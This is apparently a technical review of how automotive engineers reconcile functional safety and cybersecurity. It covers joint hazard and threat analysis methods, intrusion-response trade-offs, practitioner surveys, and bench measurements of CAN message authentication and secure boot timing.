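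Engineers can ease this conflict by letting tools read data without proof of identity and requiring it only for changes to a control unit's settings or software. A message authentication code does not hide a message's contents, and AUTOSAR requires that a receiver with no security needs can use the data without extra calculation. The same design could let a garage's tool read wheel speeds without a secret key.

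Some repairs, such as setting up a new brake sensor, require credentials to change the vehicle's settings. Someone has to decide which garages receive these credentials, and what happens when a garage loses them or a manufacturer goes out of business. If the manufacturer's servers must verify the credentials, a garage without an internet connection may be unable to finish a safety repair. A tool that works offline avoids this problem, but a thief who steals it may be able to use it for longer.

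### Sharing safety evidence without helping attackers

According to Menon and Vidalis, safety culture encourages companies to share information about accidents and near misses so that others can avoid the same mistakes. Sharing news of a security incident can also help others defend themselves, but it can spread knowledge of the weakness before they have fixed it.

Safety evidence can be sensitive even if it never mentions security. Nigam and colleagues point out that a safety assessment describes the main hazards, their possible triggers, and the mechanisms that control them. Security engineers can use this information to plan tests, and an attacker who obtained the assessment could use it to plan an attack.

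The points method in ISO/SAE 21434 gives a rough estimate of how much secrecy reduces the feasibility of an attack. The forged brake request in the earlier example scored 18 points, of which 3 were for restricted design information. If the manufacturer published that information, the total would fall to 15 and feasibility would stay at medium. If the information had been confidential, it would have scored 7 points, and publishing it would have reduced the total from 22 to 15 and raised feasibility from low to medium. The calculation leaves out any time the attacker would save by having the design.

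As a partial compromise, a manufacturer can warn its suppliers and the authorities first, then publish the details after most cars have the fix. Menon and Vidalis note that security guidance encourages information sharing but limits improper disclosure. Outsiders who want to check the manufacturer's claims still have to wait, and if old cars will never receive a fix, the details may remain dangerous for as long as those cars are in use.

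Companies can also share a conclusion without disclosing the design behind it. The targeted attack feasibility rating in the draft of ISO/SAE PAS 8475 lets a customer and a supplier do this. A regulator or independent assessor may need to see the design to judge whether the conclusion is right. Confidential access would let them check it, but the public would have to rely on the regulator's or assessor's judgment.

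### Reacting to an intrusion that may be a false alarm

Many proposed security systems for cars monitor the in-vehicle network for signs of an intruder. When one raises an alarm, the security team may want to isolate the suspect unit at once. Menon and Vidalis point out that this is not necessarily safe, because other parts of the system may depend on that unit. If it supplies the steering angle, cutting it off could disable skid correction in the middle of a bend. Dantas and Nigam describe a similar risk with firewalls, which block unauthorised messages but may accidentally block one that matters for safety.

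Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms. Suppose a car's data bus carries 1,000 messages a second and the detector wrongly flags one in a million. It would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes of driving, and few drivers would keep a car that turned off a driving function each time. Across 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, there would be about 360,000 false alarms a day.

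The engineers could require two suspicious messages in a row before the car reacts. If false alarms were independent, the car would react wrongly about once in 32 years of continuous driving. But real faults tend to cluster, and a loose connector could produce hundreds of bad messages in a second. An attacker who knew the rule could also avoid sending two suspicious messages in a row.

Ordinary faults can look like attacks in other ways. AUTOSAR allows a message and its authentication code to travel separately when they are too large to send together. If one gets lost, the receiver might match the other with the wrong partner, and the check would fail. Intrusion detection software might then report an attack that never happened. AUTOSAR therefore requires the receiver to match the two parts correctly, and its explanation adds that the system should report a lost message as lost, whatever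 the cause. This prevents one kind of false alarm, but a message may also be missing because an attacker blocked it.

Safety and security teams may also want to respond to an attack at different speeds. Menon and Vidalis note that a security team sometimes lets an attack continue in order to collect evidence or protect more valuable assets, whereas safety engineers see no benefit in letting harm continue. A company can let an attack continue on an office network where no lives are at stake, but on a car's brake network, stopping the attack has to take priority once it can affect the car's motion.

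Menon and Vidalis describe a safety approach for large systems made up of smaller ones, which is to bring the whole system to a safe state first, although this may delay isolating and examining the compromised part. In a car, that could mean warning the driver and handing over control before isolating the suspect unit. This order limits the harm from a false alarm, but a real attacker still has access during the delay.

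The response can also increase in steps. The car could first record the alarm and report it to the manufacturer, then turn off features that do not affect driving, such as remote unlocking, and restrict driving functions only if the evidence became strong. AUTOSAR's software supports one of the stronger steps by letting a receiver reject all messages on a channel that is no longer trusted. A brake unit that did this would reject every genuine request on that channel instead of just one.

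If an intrusion detector can restrict the brakes, it becomes part of the braking function, and the safety team has to assess the harm a false alarm could do. Many detectors learn from data what normal network traffic looks like. Menon and Vidalis note that existing safety standards do not recommend artificial intelligence for the most critical systems, while some security guidance relies on it. A manufacturer could limit the learning detector to sending reports and allow only a few fixed rules, which the safety team can check, to restrict the brakes. The fixed rules would probably miss some attacks that the detector would catch, and an analyst might not read the detector's report until after a crash.

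## Methods for analysing both risks together, and what engineers say of them

Joint analysis means any method that examines accidental failures and deliberate attacks in one procedure. One of its aims is to find conflicts between safety and security while the design is still on paper, when engineers can settle them cheaply. Settling them costs far more once suppliers have built the parts.

In 2020, Kavallieratos and colleagues reviewed 68 methods for analysing safety and security together, and Sabaliauskaite and colleagues summarise the results. Of these methods, 37 keep the two as separate but linked processes and 31 merge them into one. Only 20 draw on the relevant standards, and 49 do not address how to resolve a conflict once it is found. Most methods proposed for cars belong to one of four families or borrow from several.

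### Adding threats to the hazard table

The simplest approach extends the HARA that safety engineers already carry out. SAHARA, short for security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment, is the best-known example, and Macher and colleagues published it in 2015. The team goes through the system one component at a time and asks what an attacker could do to each. It uses STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six kinds of threat. For the brake request in the earlier examples, the checklist might produce this table:

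| Kind of threat | What it would mean for the brake request | Could it make the car move dangerously? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as the driver-assistance unit | Yes |
| Tampering | Someone alters a genuine request | Yes |
| Repudiation | Nobody can prove later which unit sent a request | No |
| Information disclosure | Someone reads the requests | No |
| Denial of service | A genuine request does not arrive | Yes |
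| Elevation of privilege | Other software gains the rights of the braking software | Yes |

The team rates each threat by the resources and know-how an attacker would need and by how critical the outcome would be. It then passes the threats that could violate a safety goal to the hazard analysis, where spoofing becomes a new cause of unintended braking and denial of service a new cause of failing to brake.

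SAHARA keeps the process that ISO 26262 requires, so a company can adopt it without changing much. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, object that methods adapted in this way can overlook hazards from interactions between components. If two control units each work correctly but act on different assumptions about who is braking, a table that lists components individually has no obvious row for the problem.

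### Following the control commands

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, starts from those interactions. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if no part has broken. For automatic emergency braking, its four steps would go roughly like this:

1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as injuries, and the states of the vehicle that could lead to them, such as being too close to the car in front.
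2. It draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The driver appears in it as well as the computers.
3. It takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four ways: nobody gives the command when the car needs it, somebody gives it when the car does not, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too early.
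4. It looks for scenarios that would explain each unsafe command.

STPA-Sec keeps these steps and adds threats and vulnerabilities in the last one. STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues published in 2017, combines the two analyses. It also links the abstract diagram to the physical components, so engineers can connect a bad command to the hardware and networks that carry it.

The control-structure methods have two weaknesses for carmakers. They don't produce a risk rating, which both ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 require, and the basic diagram doesn't show how a fault or an intrusion would spread through the car. They are also not widely used. *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems* (Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille, 2020) covers 95 publications from 1992 to 2018 on safety and security in systems of all kinds. Seven used STPA or a related method, 23 used formal methods, meaning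 mathematical specification and proof, and no single method stood out.

### Trees that combine faults and attacks

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top and branches downwards into its causes. Any one cause is enough if an OR gate joins the branches, while an AND gate requires all of them. An attack tree has the same structure, with an attacker's goal at the top. Kumar and Stoelinga combined the two in 2017 as attack-fault trees. These can show events that neither tree shows alone, such as an attacker disabling one brake channel after the other has failed by accident.

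Li and colleagues' 2024 paper contains a small example. The event at the top is that the car brakes although the obstacle is farther away than the safe distance. The next layer lists components that could cause it, and the layer below that divides the causes into the six STRIDE threats and ordinary failure. The bottom layer holds the possible explanations. The paper rates four attacks on two components, using the points method from ISO/SAE 21434:

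| Component | Effect of the attack | Points | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake control unit | It receives forged commands | 15 | Medium |
| Brake control unit | Genuine messages cannot reach it | 15 | Medium |
| Lidar (laser distance sensor) | It detects an obstacle that is not there | 14 | Medium |
| Lidar | It is blinded | 18 | Medium |

Any one of these would be enough, so the designers would have to deal with all four. The ratings don't help them decide where to start, because every branch has the same one. It is also unclear from the tree why a blinded lidar would make a car brake for nothing. It would more obviously make the car miss an obstacle, unless the car treats a blind sensor as a reason to stop.

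According to Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, most of the 14 methods that Kolb and colleagues compared in 2021 combine attack trees and fault trees. Kolb and colleagues found no new metrics for how safety and security affect each other, and no large case studies.

### The 2024 trial on automatic emergency braking

Li and colleagues built their tree as part of a longer procedure that combines STPA with ratings from both standards. They applied it to the emergency braking system of their experimental vehicle, which uses a lidar and a camera. The system warns the driver when an obstacle is close, adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently, and brakes by itself if the driver does not respond.

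The team began with three losses: injury, damage to the vehicle and a leak of sensitive data. It drew the control structure, then a second diagram of the real components and their connections to the outside world. From these it derived 13 control actions that could go wrong. Six concerned braking by the vehicle, four braking by the driver, and three software updates from the manufacturer's server.

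The most interesting result was a scenario in which the driver has not noticed an obstacle and does not brake because the display wrongly shows that emergency braking is working. In the control structure, the display informs the driver's decision whether to brake, so a display fault can lead to a crash. A component table would probably list the same fault as minor.

The team then set the three update actions aside, reasoning that the scenarios behind them usually also appear among the scenarios for unsafe braking. This is true of a malicious update to the brakes, but a data leak, which the team had listed as a loss, would never appear in a tree with a braking error at the top.

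The procedure revealed conflicts between safety constraints, such as limits on network delay, and security constraints, such as authenticating every control unit. A table in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* marks six, involving four security constraints and three safety constraints. All six are about delay, because encryption, authentication and intrusion detection take time. The paper recommends a balance but does not estimate the delay in milliseconds, so an engineer could not tell from it whether the brakes would still respond in time.

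For attacks, the procedure replaces the two standards' ratings with a single matrix that combines controllability (0 to 3), severity (0 to 3) and attack feasibility (1 to 5). The matrix in effect adds the three scores and subtracts 2. Unwanted braking at high speed scored 3 for controllability and 2 for severity, and each attack scored 3 for feasibility, so the result was 3 + 2 + 3 − 2 = 6. A second table converts this to ASIL C and a security risk level of 4.

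The matrix leaves out exposure, which makes sense for an attacker who can choose the moment. It also lowers the risk when the driver can correct the car, which the standard TARA does not do. But the conversion to an ASIL is hard to defend. If the manufacturer made the attack much harder, so that feasibility fell from 3 to 1, the total would fall to 4. The table converts that to ASIL B, although unwanted braking would be as dangerous as before. If someone published a tool that raised feasibility to 4, the total would be 7 and the same brakes would need ASIL D. Suppliers cannot change how strictly they develop a part every time attackers' tools improve.

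Also, despite its name, the matrix partly unifies safety and security analysis. Scenarios that involve only accidental failure still go through the ordinary HARA, so the brake system could end up with one ASIL for faults and another for attacks.

Li and colleagues compared their procedure on paper, attribute by attribute, with four others: failure mode and effects analysis (which lists the ways each part can fail), attack trees, a combined rating method called US2, and an earlier version of STPA for vehicles. Only their procedure and the earlier STPA version included the driver, and only those two were rated high in complexity. They conclude that the new procedure can identify a wider range of causes. That may well be true, but they did not apply the other four to the same braking system and count what each one found, or record how many hours each took. The developers also carried out the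 trial themselves, so it does not show how engineers in a car company would manage with the procedure.

Engineers can check such an analysis by deliberately causing the failures it predicts. *Interplay Between Safety and Security*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, describes how the institute injects faults and simulated attacks into models of a system and its communications, then studies the effects on safety and security. A team could use this method to test whether blinding a lidar makes the car brake as predicted.

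### What a copula model can and cannot calculate

Probabilistic models replace ratings with numbers. A Bayesian network connects events through the probability of one given another. A Markov model follows a system as it moves between states such as working, degraded and compromised. Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, argue that most earlier methods place safety and security side by side without modelling how one affects the other. Their alternative uses a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one.

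A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint probability, given an assumption about how strongly the events are linked. Suppose a device has a 10 percent chance of a hardware failure and a 40 percent chance of a successful attack within some period. If the two are independent, the chance that both happen is 10 percent of 40 percent, or 4 percent. If the hardware fails only in cases where an attack also succeeds, the chance is 10 percent. If the two never happen together, it is zero. A copula covers the range from zero to 10 percent, usually with one adjustable number. In the normal copula, that number is a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the events are independent.

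Li and colleagues modelled a commercial driver-assistance device. They modelled its hardware failures with the Weibull distribution, which is standard in reliability engineering and gives the chance of failure by time t as 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^K). λ sets the time scale, and K determines how the failure rate changes with age. The rate falls if K is below 1, stays constant if K is 1, and rises if K is above 1. They used K = 0.5 for early defects, 1 for normal life and 3 for wear-out, and chose λ in each case so that the device lasted 12.5 years on average.

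For attacks, the model multiplies the number of attempts per hour by the chance that each one succeeds. Attempts increase over time. The chance of success also increases, up to a limit, as attackers learn. Once the manufacturer releases a patch, both decline exponentially.

The attack figures come partly from a hacking contest in which 48 teams attacked 16 driver-assistance devices over 72 hours. The researchers fitted a formula for the growth in attempts to the contest's records. The fit looks poor, because the formula gives about 2,700 attempts by hour 56, whereas the contest recorded 161,559, or about 10,000 per device. No team broke into a device, so the researchers had no success rate to measure and assumed an initial chance of 3 in 100,000 per attempt. With this assumption and a patch at hour 60, the model gives a 44 percent chance of a successful attack by hour 200.

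They had to assume the dependence too, since they knew of no data set that records attacks and faults in the same component. For a new device with K = 0.5, the chance of a hardware failure by hour 200 is 5.9 percent. The chance that the device has suffered both a hardware failure and a successful attack varies widely with ρ:

| Assumed ρ | Chance of both by hour 200 |
|---|---|
| −0.65 | 0.2 percent |
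| −0.27 | 1.4 percent |
| 0 | 2.6 percent |
| 0.27 | 3.9 percent |
| 0.65 | 5.4 percent |

The highest figure is 27 times the lowest, and the gap comes entirely from the value assumed for ρ, which nobody has measured. Its sign is uncertain too. A successful attack might overload a component and make it fail, which would make ρ positive. The paper also gives an example of a negative ρ, in which an attack makes the system switch to a spare channel and so suppresses a fault.

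When the researchers delayed the simulated patch from hour 24 to hour 48, the chance of both failures by hour 200 roughly doubled with the normal copula. The delay made less difference with the two copulas set to stronger dependence, because the joint chance was already close to the chance of a hardware failure alone. That is its upper limit, and a patch does not change it.

A second part of the model estimates how much one kind of failure raises the chance of the other. With ρ = 0.39, hardware faults raised the chance of a successful attack from 33 to 41 percent. Attacks raised the chance of a hardware failure only from 20.18 to 20.32 percent. Most of the 20 percent is a starting value the researchers chose to keep the calculation stable. They report that this part of the model becomes unreliable if the patch comes late or the dependence is strong.

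The paper proves that stronger dependence raises the joint probability and that earlier patching lowers it. Both results are sound, but they follow almost directly from the assumptions. The copulas it uses give a higher joint probability when the dependence is stronger, and attacks in the model decline as soon as a patch is released. Real cars don't all receive a patch at once, and an attacker may study the patch to find the flaw it fixes.

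The wear-out case is weaker because the model starts every device at age zero. With K = 3, the chance of a hardware failure in 200 hours is then about 4 in a billion. By the same formula, the chance for a device that had already run for 12.5 years would be about 0.4 percent, nearly a million times higher. The simulation therefore provides little information about old cars, where worn parts and missing patches are most likely to occur together.

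The joint probability helps engineers answer questions such as whether a spare channel would still be available during an attack, but they should not treat it as the probability of an accident. If someone forges a brake command and every part works correctly, the model records a successful attack but no joint failure, although the car may crash.

### One process or two

The case for a single process is based on the problems of using separate teams. Li and colleagues' 2024 paper lists duplicated work, results that are hard to reconcile because the teams use different methods, and the lack of a combined view of risk. *A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles* extends the argument to SOTIF, the safety of functions that work as designed, and argues that analysing functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity separately creates serious risks when a problem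 involves all three. The roadside attack that deceives a camera is one example.

Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues (2025), in *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*, use the example of a braking system to point out that a separate HARA and TARA can produce requirements that no design could satisfy together, even though each set might look complete and consistent to the team that wrote it. They do not conclude that one team must do everything. They classify the ways requirements can interact, including after a change to the system, and suggest that engineers can use the classification even without formal mathematics.

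Von Wedel and Arndt argued in 2018 that a joint process "seems unreasonable" because the two fields implement their work so differently. They preferred parallel processes with deliberate links. SAE J3061, the security guidebook then in force, was intentionally structured much like ISO 26262, and they took this as proof that two processes can match step by step. The teams could also share some work, since both need to check data integrity, keep components from interfering with each other and analyse the system's architecture. Eames and Moffett had similarly concluded in 1999 that unifying the two kinds of risk analysis is inappropriate in most situations and that harmonising them is better. Specialists then keep their own techniques and don't need retraining.

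Sabaliauskaite and colleagues turned this second position into a procedure, TOMSAC, in which the design, safety and security teams meet seven times. They meet three times in the concept phase, to agree first on roles, then on goals, then on requirements and measures. The other four meetings cover the system design, the hardware and software requirements, the detailed design, and the rules for production, use and scrapping.

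Before the third and fourth meetings, the security team sends a list of its measures to the safety team, which marks whether each one helps to meet a safety requirement, is a condition for meeting it, or may violate it. The safety team also sends its list to the security team. In the braking example, the security team might propose rejecting every brake request that fails a security check, and the safety team would mark this as a possible violation of the requirement to brake for an obstacle. The teams would then compare alternatives, such as the reduced braking described earlier, while the design can still change.

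The full procedure uses 26 tables, which the researchers built a spreadsheet tool to generate. They tried the procedure on a platoon, a group of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio. It identified a conflict between encryption and the need for fast messages, and they suggest lighter encryption to resolve it. For the conflict between updating a vehicle and keeping it in service, they suggest two memory banks, so the vehicle can run on one while the new software installs in the other. Like the emergency-braking trial, this was a demonstration by the method's developers. The paper does not report how long the tables took to fill in or whether doing the HARA and TARA separately would have missed the same conflicts.

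In cars, the division of work among suppliers also favours separate safety and security processes. A carmaker buys its brake unit, telematics unit and gateway from different companies, each with its own engineers and contract. In a 2019 paper on a design method, by contrast, Apvrille and Li assume that one person or team is responsible for the initial design, which makes it fairly easy to harmonise safety, security and performance. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues think the paper concerns smaller systems.

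The two positions are partly compatible, because a company can share some steps and separate others. The emergency-braking trial supports a shared search for dangerous scenarios, since its control diagram could represent a forged command, a sensor fault and a misinformed driver. It counts against a shared rating, because the shared rating made the ASIL depend on attackers' tools. It seems most reasonable to share a description of the system, a list of dangerous motions and a scheduled review of conflicts, but to calculate the ASIL and the security risk value separately. This remains a judgement, because no published trial has compared a merged team with two linked teams on the same system.

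Some people worry more that companies will merge safety and cybersecurity too far. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity and the development of software-defined vehicles*, an opinion article, argues that many car companies make the same systems engineers responsible for both and then treat cybersecurity as a part of safety. It recommends making security a separate concern throughout the organisation. By that argument, SAHARA, which keeps only the threats that matter to a hazard, would presumably be part of the problem if a company did nothing else.

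### What engineers report about working together

It is unclear how car companies organise this work. Li and colleagues state that different teams typically handle safety and security, while Help Net Security describes one team doing both. Each account may be true of some companies, but neither gives the number of companies it applies to.

The most direct evidence is an exploratory 2018 survey of European automotive organisations, summarised by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues. Most did not actively consider how safety and security requirements depend on each other. Respondents had a fairly uniform understanding of how the two fields differ, so lack of awareness was not the main reason. They had trouble with complexity, tracing requirements through a project, managing changes and finding the resources. Responsibility was also spread out, because each field's objectives extended across several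 organisations. The survey predates ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155, so it cannot show how companies work under the current rules.

More recent interviews suggest that some of the same difficulties remain. In *From missile warhead to smart fridge*, Herrmann, Specht and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight experts from several industries about how they keep track of the documents, code and tests that matter for safety or security. The interviewees had no common definition of what counted, which depended on regulations, company processes, technical features and their own judgement. The researchers regard this variety as normal rather than a deficiency, but they found that alignment between teams was still a concern. In a car company, for example, the security team could change a file without telling the safety team because only one of them had marked it as relevant.

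*Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (2024) reports on interviews in six companies and describes their management of security evidence as immature. The interviews covered who handles the evidence, where they store it and who may see it. A joint safety argument needs this information. If nobody knows which test report supports the claim that attackers cannot forge brake requests, the safety team cannot check whether the claim still holds after an update. The paper also notes that research on combining the two fields has concentrated on safety, while companies have to provide evidence for both.

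*Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) asked safety practitioners in several industries whether poor collaboration with security engineers harmed safety work. *System Safety Practice* (2018), another account of that survey, notes that the researchers had examined accident reports and found none that gave an IT security problem as a root cause. They thought this deserved further investigation, given the known security threats to vehicles. Interviewees in the same research described an unclear division of tasks between systems and software engineering, and said more than once that safety practice was less developed in cars than in fields such as aerospace. An unclear division would make it harder to decide who is responsible for a measure like message authentication, which is software that affects the whole braking system.

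Carmakers see a need for outside help. Fraunhofer IEM's *Analysis of the interaction between security and safety measures* describes the German research institute's project with BMW to identify threats to both safety and security as early as possible in development. Standards bodies and researchers have also tried to define when the safety and security teams should meet. Schmittner, Ma and colleagues, at the Austrian Institute of Technology, planned to study the "interaction points" in the second edition of ISO 26262 as part of AQUAS, a European research project that began in 2017. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues list the project's case studies as air traffic control, medical devices, railway carriages, industrial drives and space computers, with none on cars.

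These studies rely on what people say about their own work, and people may describe the official process instead of what they do under a deadline. Companies with serious problems have good reasons to refuse an interview, and eight interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. The choice of participants also limits what a study can find. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) used a workshop and interviews at car companies to study structured arguments that a vehicle is secure. Its participants were mostly security specialists, with one safety expert and one functional safety assessor, so few of them could have raised safety engineers' complaints about security engineers.

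Engineers' own accounts are least useful for studying ratings. An engineer can say that the safety and security teams disagree about how serious a threat is, but this does not show how far apart their ratings are or which is more accurate. To find out, a researcher would have to give several pairs of safety and security teams the same brake system to assess, collect their ratings and lists of conflicts, and then test the system to see which of the predicted problems occur.

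## What protecting messages costs in time and bandwidth, measured on the bench

Message authentication codes protect brake and steering commands against forgery, but they use network bandwidth and add processing time in every control unit that handles them. Researchers measure both on a test bench, usually a few development boards wired together outside a car. The calculation is now fast enough for most control messages. The larger problems are limited bandwidth on older networks and control units restarting while the car is moving.

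### How a control unit checks a message

AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) describes the usual scheme. The sending and receiving units hold copies of the same secret key, and each keeps a freshness value, normally a counter that goes up with every message. A protected brake request works like this:

1. The sender combines the message's identifier, the request and the full counter, and runs them through a calculation that uses the key. The usual calculation, AES-CMAC, produces a 128-bit code.
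2. The sender transmits the request with the last 8 bits of the counter and the first 24 bits of the code. It then adds one to its counter.
3. The receiver works out the full counter and repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key.
4. If the first 24 bits match, the receiver passes the request to the braking software.

In step 3 the receiver has to fill in the part of the counter that the sender left out. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha (2026), in *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness*, use the smallest number above the last accepted one that ends in the bits sent. Suppose the last accepted message was number 1,000 and the next one carries 8 counter bits with the value 5. The next number that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 256 is 1,029, so the receiver can accept the message even though it missed the 28 before it.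 If an attacker replays message 1,000, the receiver takes it for number 1,256, calculates a different code and rejects it.

### The space a code takes up

A classic CAN message carries at most 8 bytes of data, and the 24-bit code and 8-bit freshness value take up 4 of them, or half. CAN FD, a newer version of the bus, carries up to 64 bytes per message, so the same 4 bytes take up a sixteenth.

| Protection | Bytes needed | Share of a classic message | Share of a 64-byte CAN FD message |
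|---|---|---|---|
| 24-bit code, 8-bit freshness value | 4 | 50% | 6% |
| 28-bit code, 4-bit freshness value | 4 | 50% | 6% |
| 64-bit code, 8-bit freshness value | 9 | Does not fit | 14% |
| 128-bit code, 16-bit freshness value | 18 | Does not fit | 28% |

The first two rows are standard AUTOSAR profiles, and the last is Krishnamoorthy and Nandha's design.

A random guess at a 24-bit code has a 1 in 16,777,216 chance of being right. A classic bus running at 500 kbit/s can carry about 3,700 full messages a second, so an attacker who filled it with guesses would succeed after about 75 minutes on average. The flood would also block genuine messages, and the car would malfunction long before then. AUTOSAR cites the view of NIST, the American standards institute, that 64 bits or more give enough protection against guessing. At the same rate, guessing a 64-bit code would take about 160 million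 years on average.

Shorter codes are easier to guess. *LCAP*, a master's thesis by Mohan, fits everything into one classic message by using 3 bytes for data, 3 for the counter and 2 for the code. Mohan estimates that guessing a 16-bit code on a 250 kbit/s bus would take about 17 seconds on average, and relies on the receiver to notice and limit the burst of wrong codes.

If the data already fill a classic message, the code has to go in a second one. *CANASTA*, by Ikumapayi, Olufowobi and colleagues, analyses how this affects delivery times. In the worst case, a classic message with the shorter type of identifier takes 55 bits plus 10 for each byte of data. A full message is therefore 135 bits, and a second message with 4 bytes of protection adds 95. On a 500 kbit/s bus that carries 2,000 full messages a second, protecting all of them would raise the load from 54 to 92 percent.

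Authentication also makes deadlines harder to meet, because a message has to wait for any message already on the bus and for all those with higher priority. Suppose a full-length brake request waits for one message already on the bus and 20 with higher priority. Without authentication, it arrives after at most 5.9 ms. If the request and the 20 higher-priority messages each need a second message, it arrives after at most 9.9 ms. One transmission error would then add about 0.3 ms and could make the request miss a 10 ms deadline. These times are calculated from the formula, not measured on the bench, but they are consistent with the paper's assessment that AUTOSAR's scheme does not suit classic CAN well.

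Sending a single authentication code for a whole batch of messages saves space. Ikumapayi and colleagues mention a proposal for lorries that would authenticate all the messages from a one-second interval together. A brake unit would have to either act on requests before checking them or wait up to a second, during which a lorry at 72 km/h travels 20 metres.

CAN FD removes most of this conflict. An 8-byte command with 4 bytes of protection fits into a 12-byte message, which would take at most about 20 microseconds (µs) longer to send at 2 Mbit/s. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha use a stronger code and always send 64 bytes, so their message occupies the bus for 386 µs, compared with 154 µs for the unprotected command. If the sender repeats it every 10 ms, it uses 3.9 percent of the bus time instead of 1.5 percent. However, a manufacturer cannot move an older car to CAN FD with a software update,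 because its control units would need different network hardware.

### How long the brakes can wait

Any delay uses up part of the fault-tolerant time interval, the time a fault takes to become dangerous. The system must detect the fault and reach the safe state within that interval (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024). An automated car that must keep driving after a fault has to finish switching to the backup channel within the same interval (*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, 2021).

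Suppose the interval for a steering function is 100 ms and the steering unit expects a message every 10 ms. If the unit treats three missing messages in a row as a fault, detection takes about 30 ms. If switching off the motor takes another 20 ms, about 50 ms remain. Authentication uses some of that margin because the sender and receiver each have to do the calculation.

Capra (2025), in *Performance analysis of MAC algorithms*, timed nine ways of calculating a message authentication code, eight of them on an Infineon AURIX TC397, a microcontroller made for cars. Its main processor took 45 µs to run AES-CMAC on 16 bytes. The chip's hardware security module, a separate unit that stores keys and does cryptography, took 14.4 µs, including 6.4 µs to return the result. SipHash, a lighter calculation, took 3 µs on the main processor. In two other recent sets of bench tests, Krishnamoorthy and Nandha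 built the code calculation into an Artix-7, a programmable chip, and Mohan used the 8-bit ATmega328P processor found on Arduino hobby boards.

| Hardware and method | Time at both ends | Share of a 10 ms message cycle |
|---|---|---|
| ATmega328P, software | 823 µs | 8.2% |
| AURIX TC397, AES-CMAC in software | 90 µs | 0.9% |
| AURIX TC397, AES-CMAC in the security module | 29 µs | 0.3% |
| AURIX TC397, SipHash in software | 6 µs | 0.06% |
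| Artix-7, built-in circuit (simulated) | 1.3 µs | 0.01% |

The times in the AURIX rows are twice the time for one calculation. A car at 72 km/h travels less than 2 mm in 90 µs, so even the slower AURIX method makes no practical difference to a single brake request. *Design and Experimental Validation of Secure Controller Area Network Messaging* (Natale, Dibenedetto and Dell'Olio, 2025) reports a similar result for encryption, which hides a message's contents. On a bench with four general-purpose STM32 boards, encrypting 16 bytes in software raised the time between request and response from 540 to 829 µs, well within the application's 5 ms limit.

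The calculation matters more when a unit has many messages to check. Mohan measured a processor load of 11.4 percent at 100 messages a second, so nine such streams would overload the chip. An AURIX core that checked 2,000 messages a second in software would use 9 percent of its time. Some traffic also has far tighter limits than a brake request. Allen, Bowden and colleagues (2023) found in *WIP*, a study of Ethernet networks in cars, that the delay sometimes has to stay below 0.1 ms. AES-CMAC in software on the AURIX would use nine-tenths of that, not counting transmission time.

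Belitz (2022), an engineer at the chipmaker Renesas, writes in *The Art of Networking (Series 8)* that a central security module becomes a bottleneck when it has to handle hundreds of messages, mostly because it takes work to set up each job and copy data in and out. If 20 messages reached the AURIX module at once and it took 14.4 µs to process each in turn, the last would be ready after 288 µs.

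Renesas tried building message protection into the network controller for CAN XL, the generation after CAN FD. According to Belitz, protecting one fully loaded bus in software would take a quarter of a 400 MHz processor's time. A prototype circuit finished the work well within the time each message spent on the bus. Renesas has a commercial interest in this result because it sells such chips, but Krishnamoorthy and Nandha's independent design gives a similar result for CAN FD. In cars with controllers like these, the calculation is no longer an obstacle to meeting deadlines.

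### When a control unit restarts

A receiver has to remember its counter when it loses power, or an attacker could switch the receiver off and on and then replay old messages. Saving every value would wear out the memory chip, so Krishnamoorthy and Nandha save a ceiling above the current value and raise it about once every 1,024 messages. After a restart, each unit continues from its ceiling.

This protects against replay but can disrupt braking. If only the receiver restarts, its ceiling may be up to 1,536 above the counter of the last message it accepted. It then rejects genuine messages until the sender's counter catches up, which can take about 15 seconds at one message every 10 ms. That is 150 times the interval in the steering example and 170,000 times the delay from AES-CMAC on the AURIX.

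Saving the ceiling every 16 messages would reduce the loss to 24 messages, or about a quarter of a second. But by the paper's method of estimating wear, the memory would last about 47 days instead of 8.3 years. Spreading the records over more of the chip would roughly quadruple both lifetimes. It would be quicker for the two units to exchange the full counter after a restart, but the prototype cannot do this. *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* proposes a faster way to do it for AUTOSAR's scheme.

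A restarting unit may also have to check that nobody has altered its software, which engineers call secure boot. Budak, Safieh and colleagues (2026) timed this in *An Efficient Secure Boot Mechanism Leveraging DICE as a Use Case*, using a small 50 KB program on an LPC55S69, a 96 MHz chip not made specifically for cars. Start-up took 108 to 280 ms when the chip checked a digital signature, depending on the method and on whether the chip's hashing circuit was used. They then had the chip check the signature only once, after installation or an update, and store a code made with its own secret key. Later starts took about 15 ms with the hashing circuit and 89 ms without it.

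At 108 km/h, a car travels 8.4 metres in 280 ms and less than half a metre in 15 ms. The time saved is proportionally smaller for larger programs, because the chip still has to read all the software. Start-up delay is also a problem in engine control, since the unit may have to restart while the engine is turning. *Secure Boot Implementation for Hard Real-Time Powertrain System* (2017), from a Hyundai Autron project that used an AURIX chip, suggests dividing the work among the chip's processor cores.

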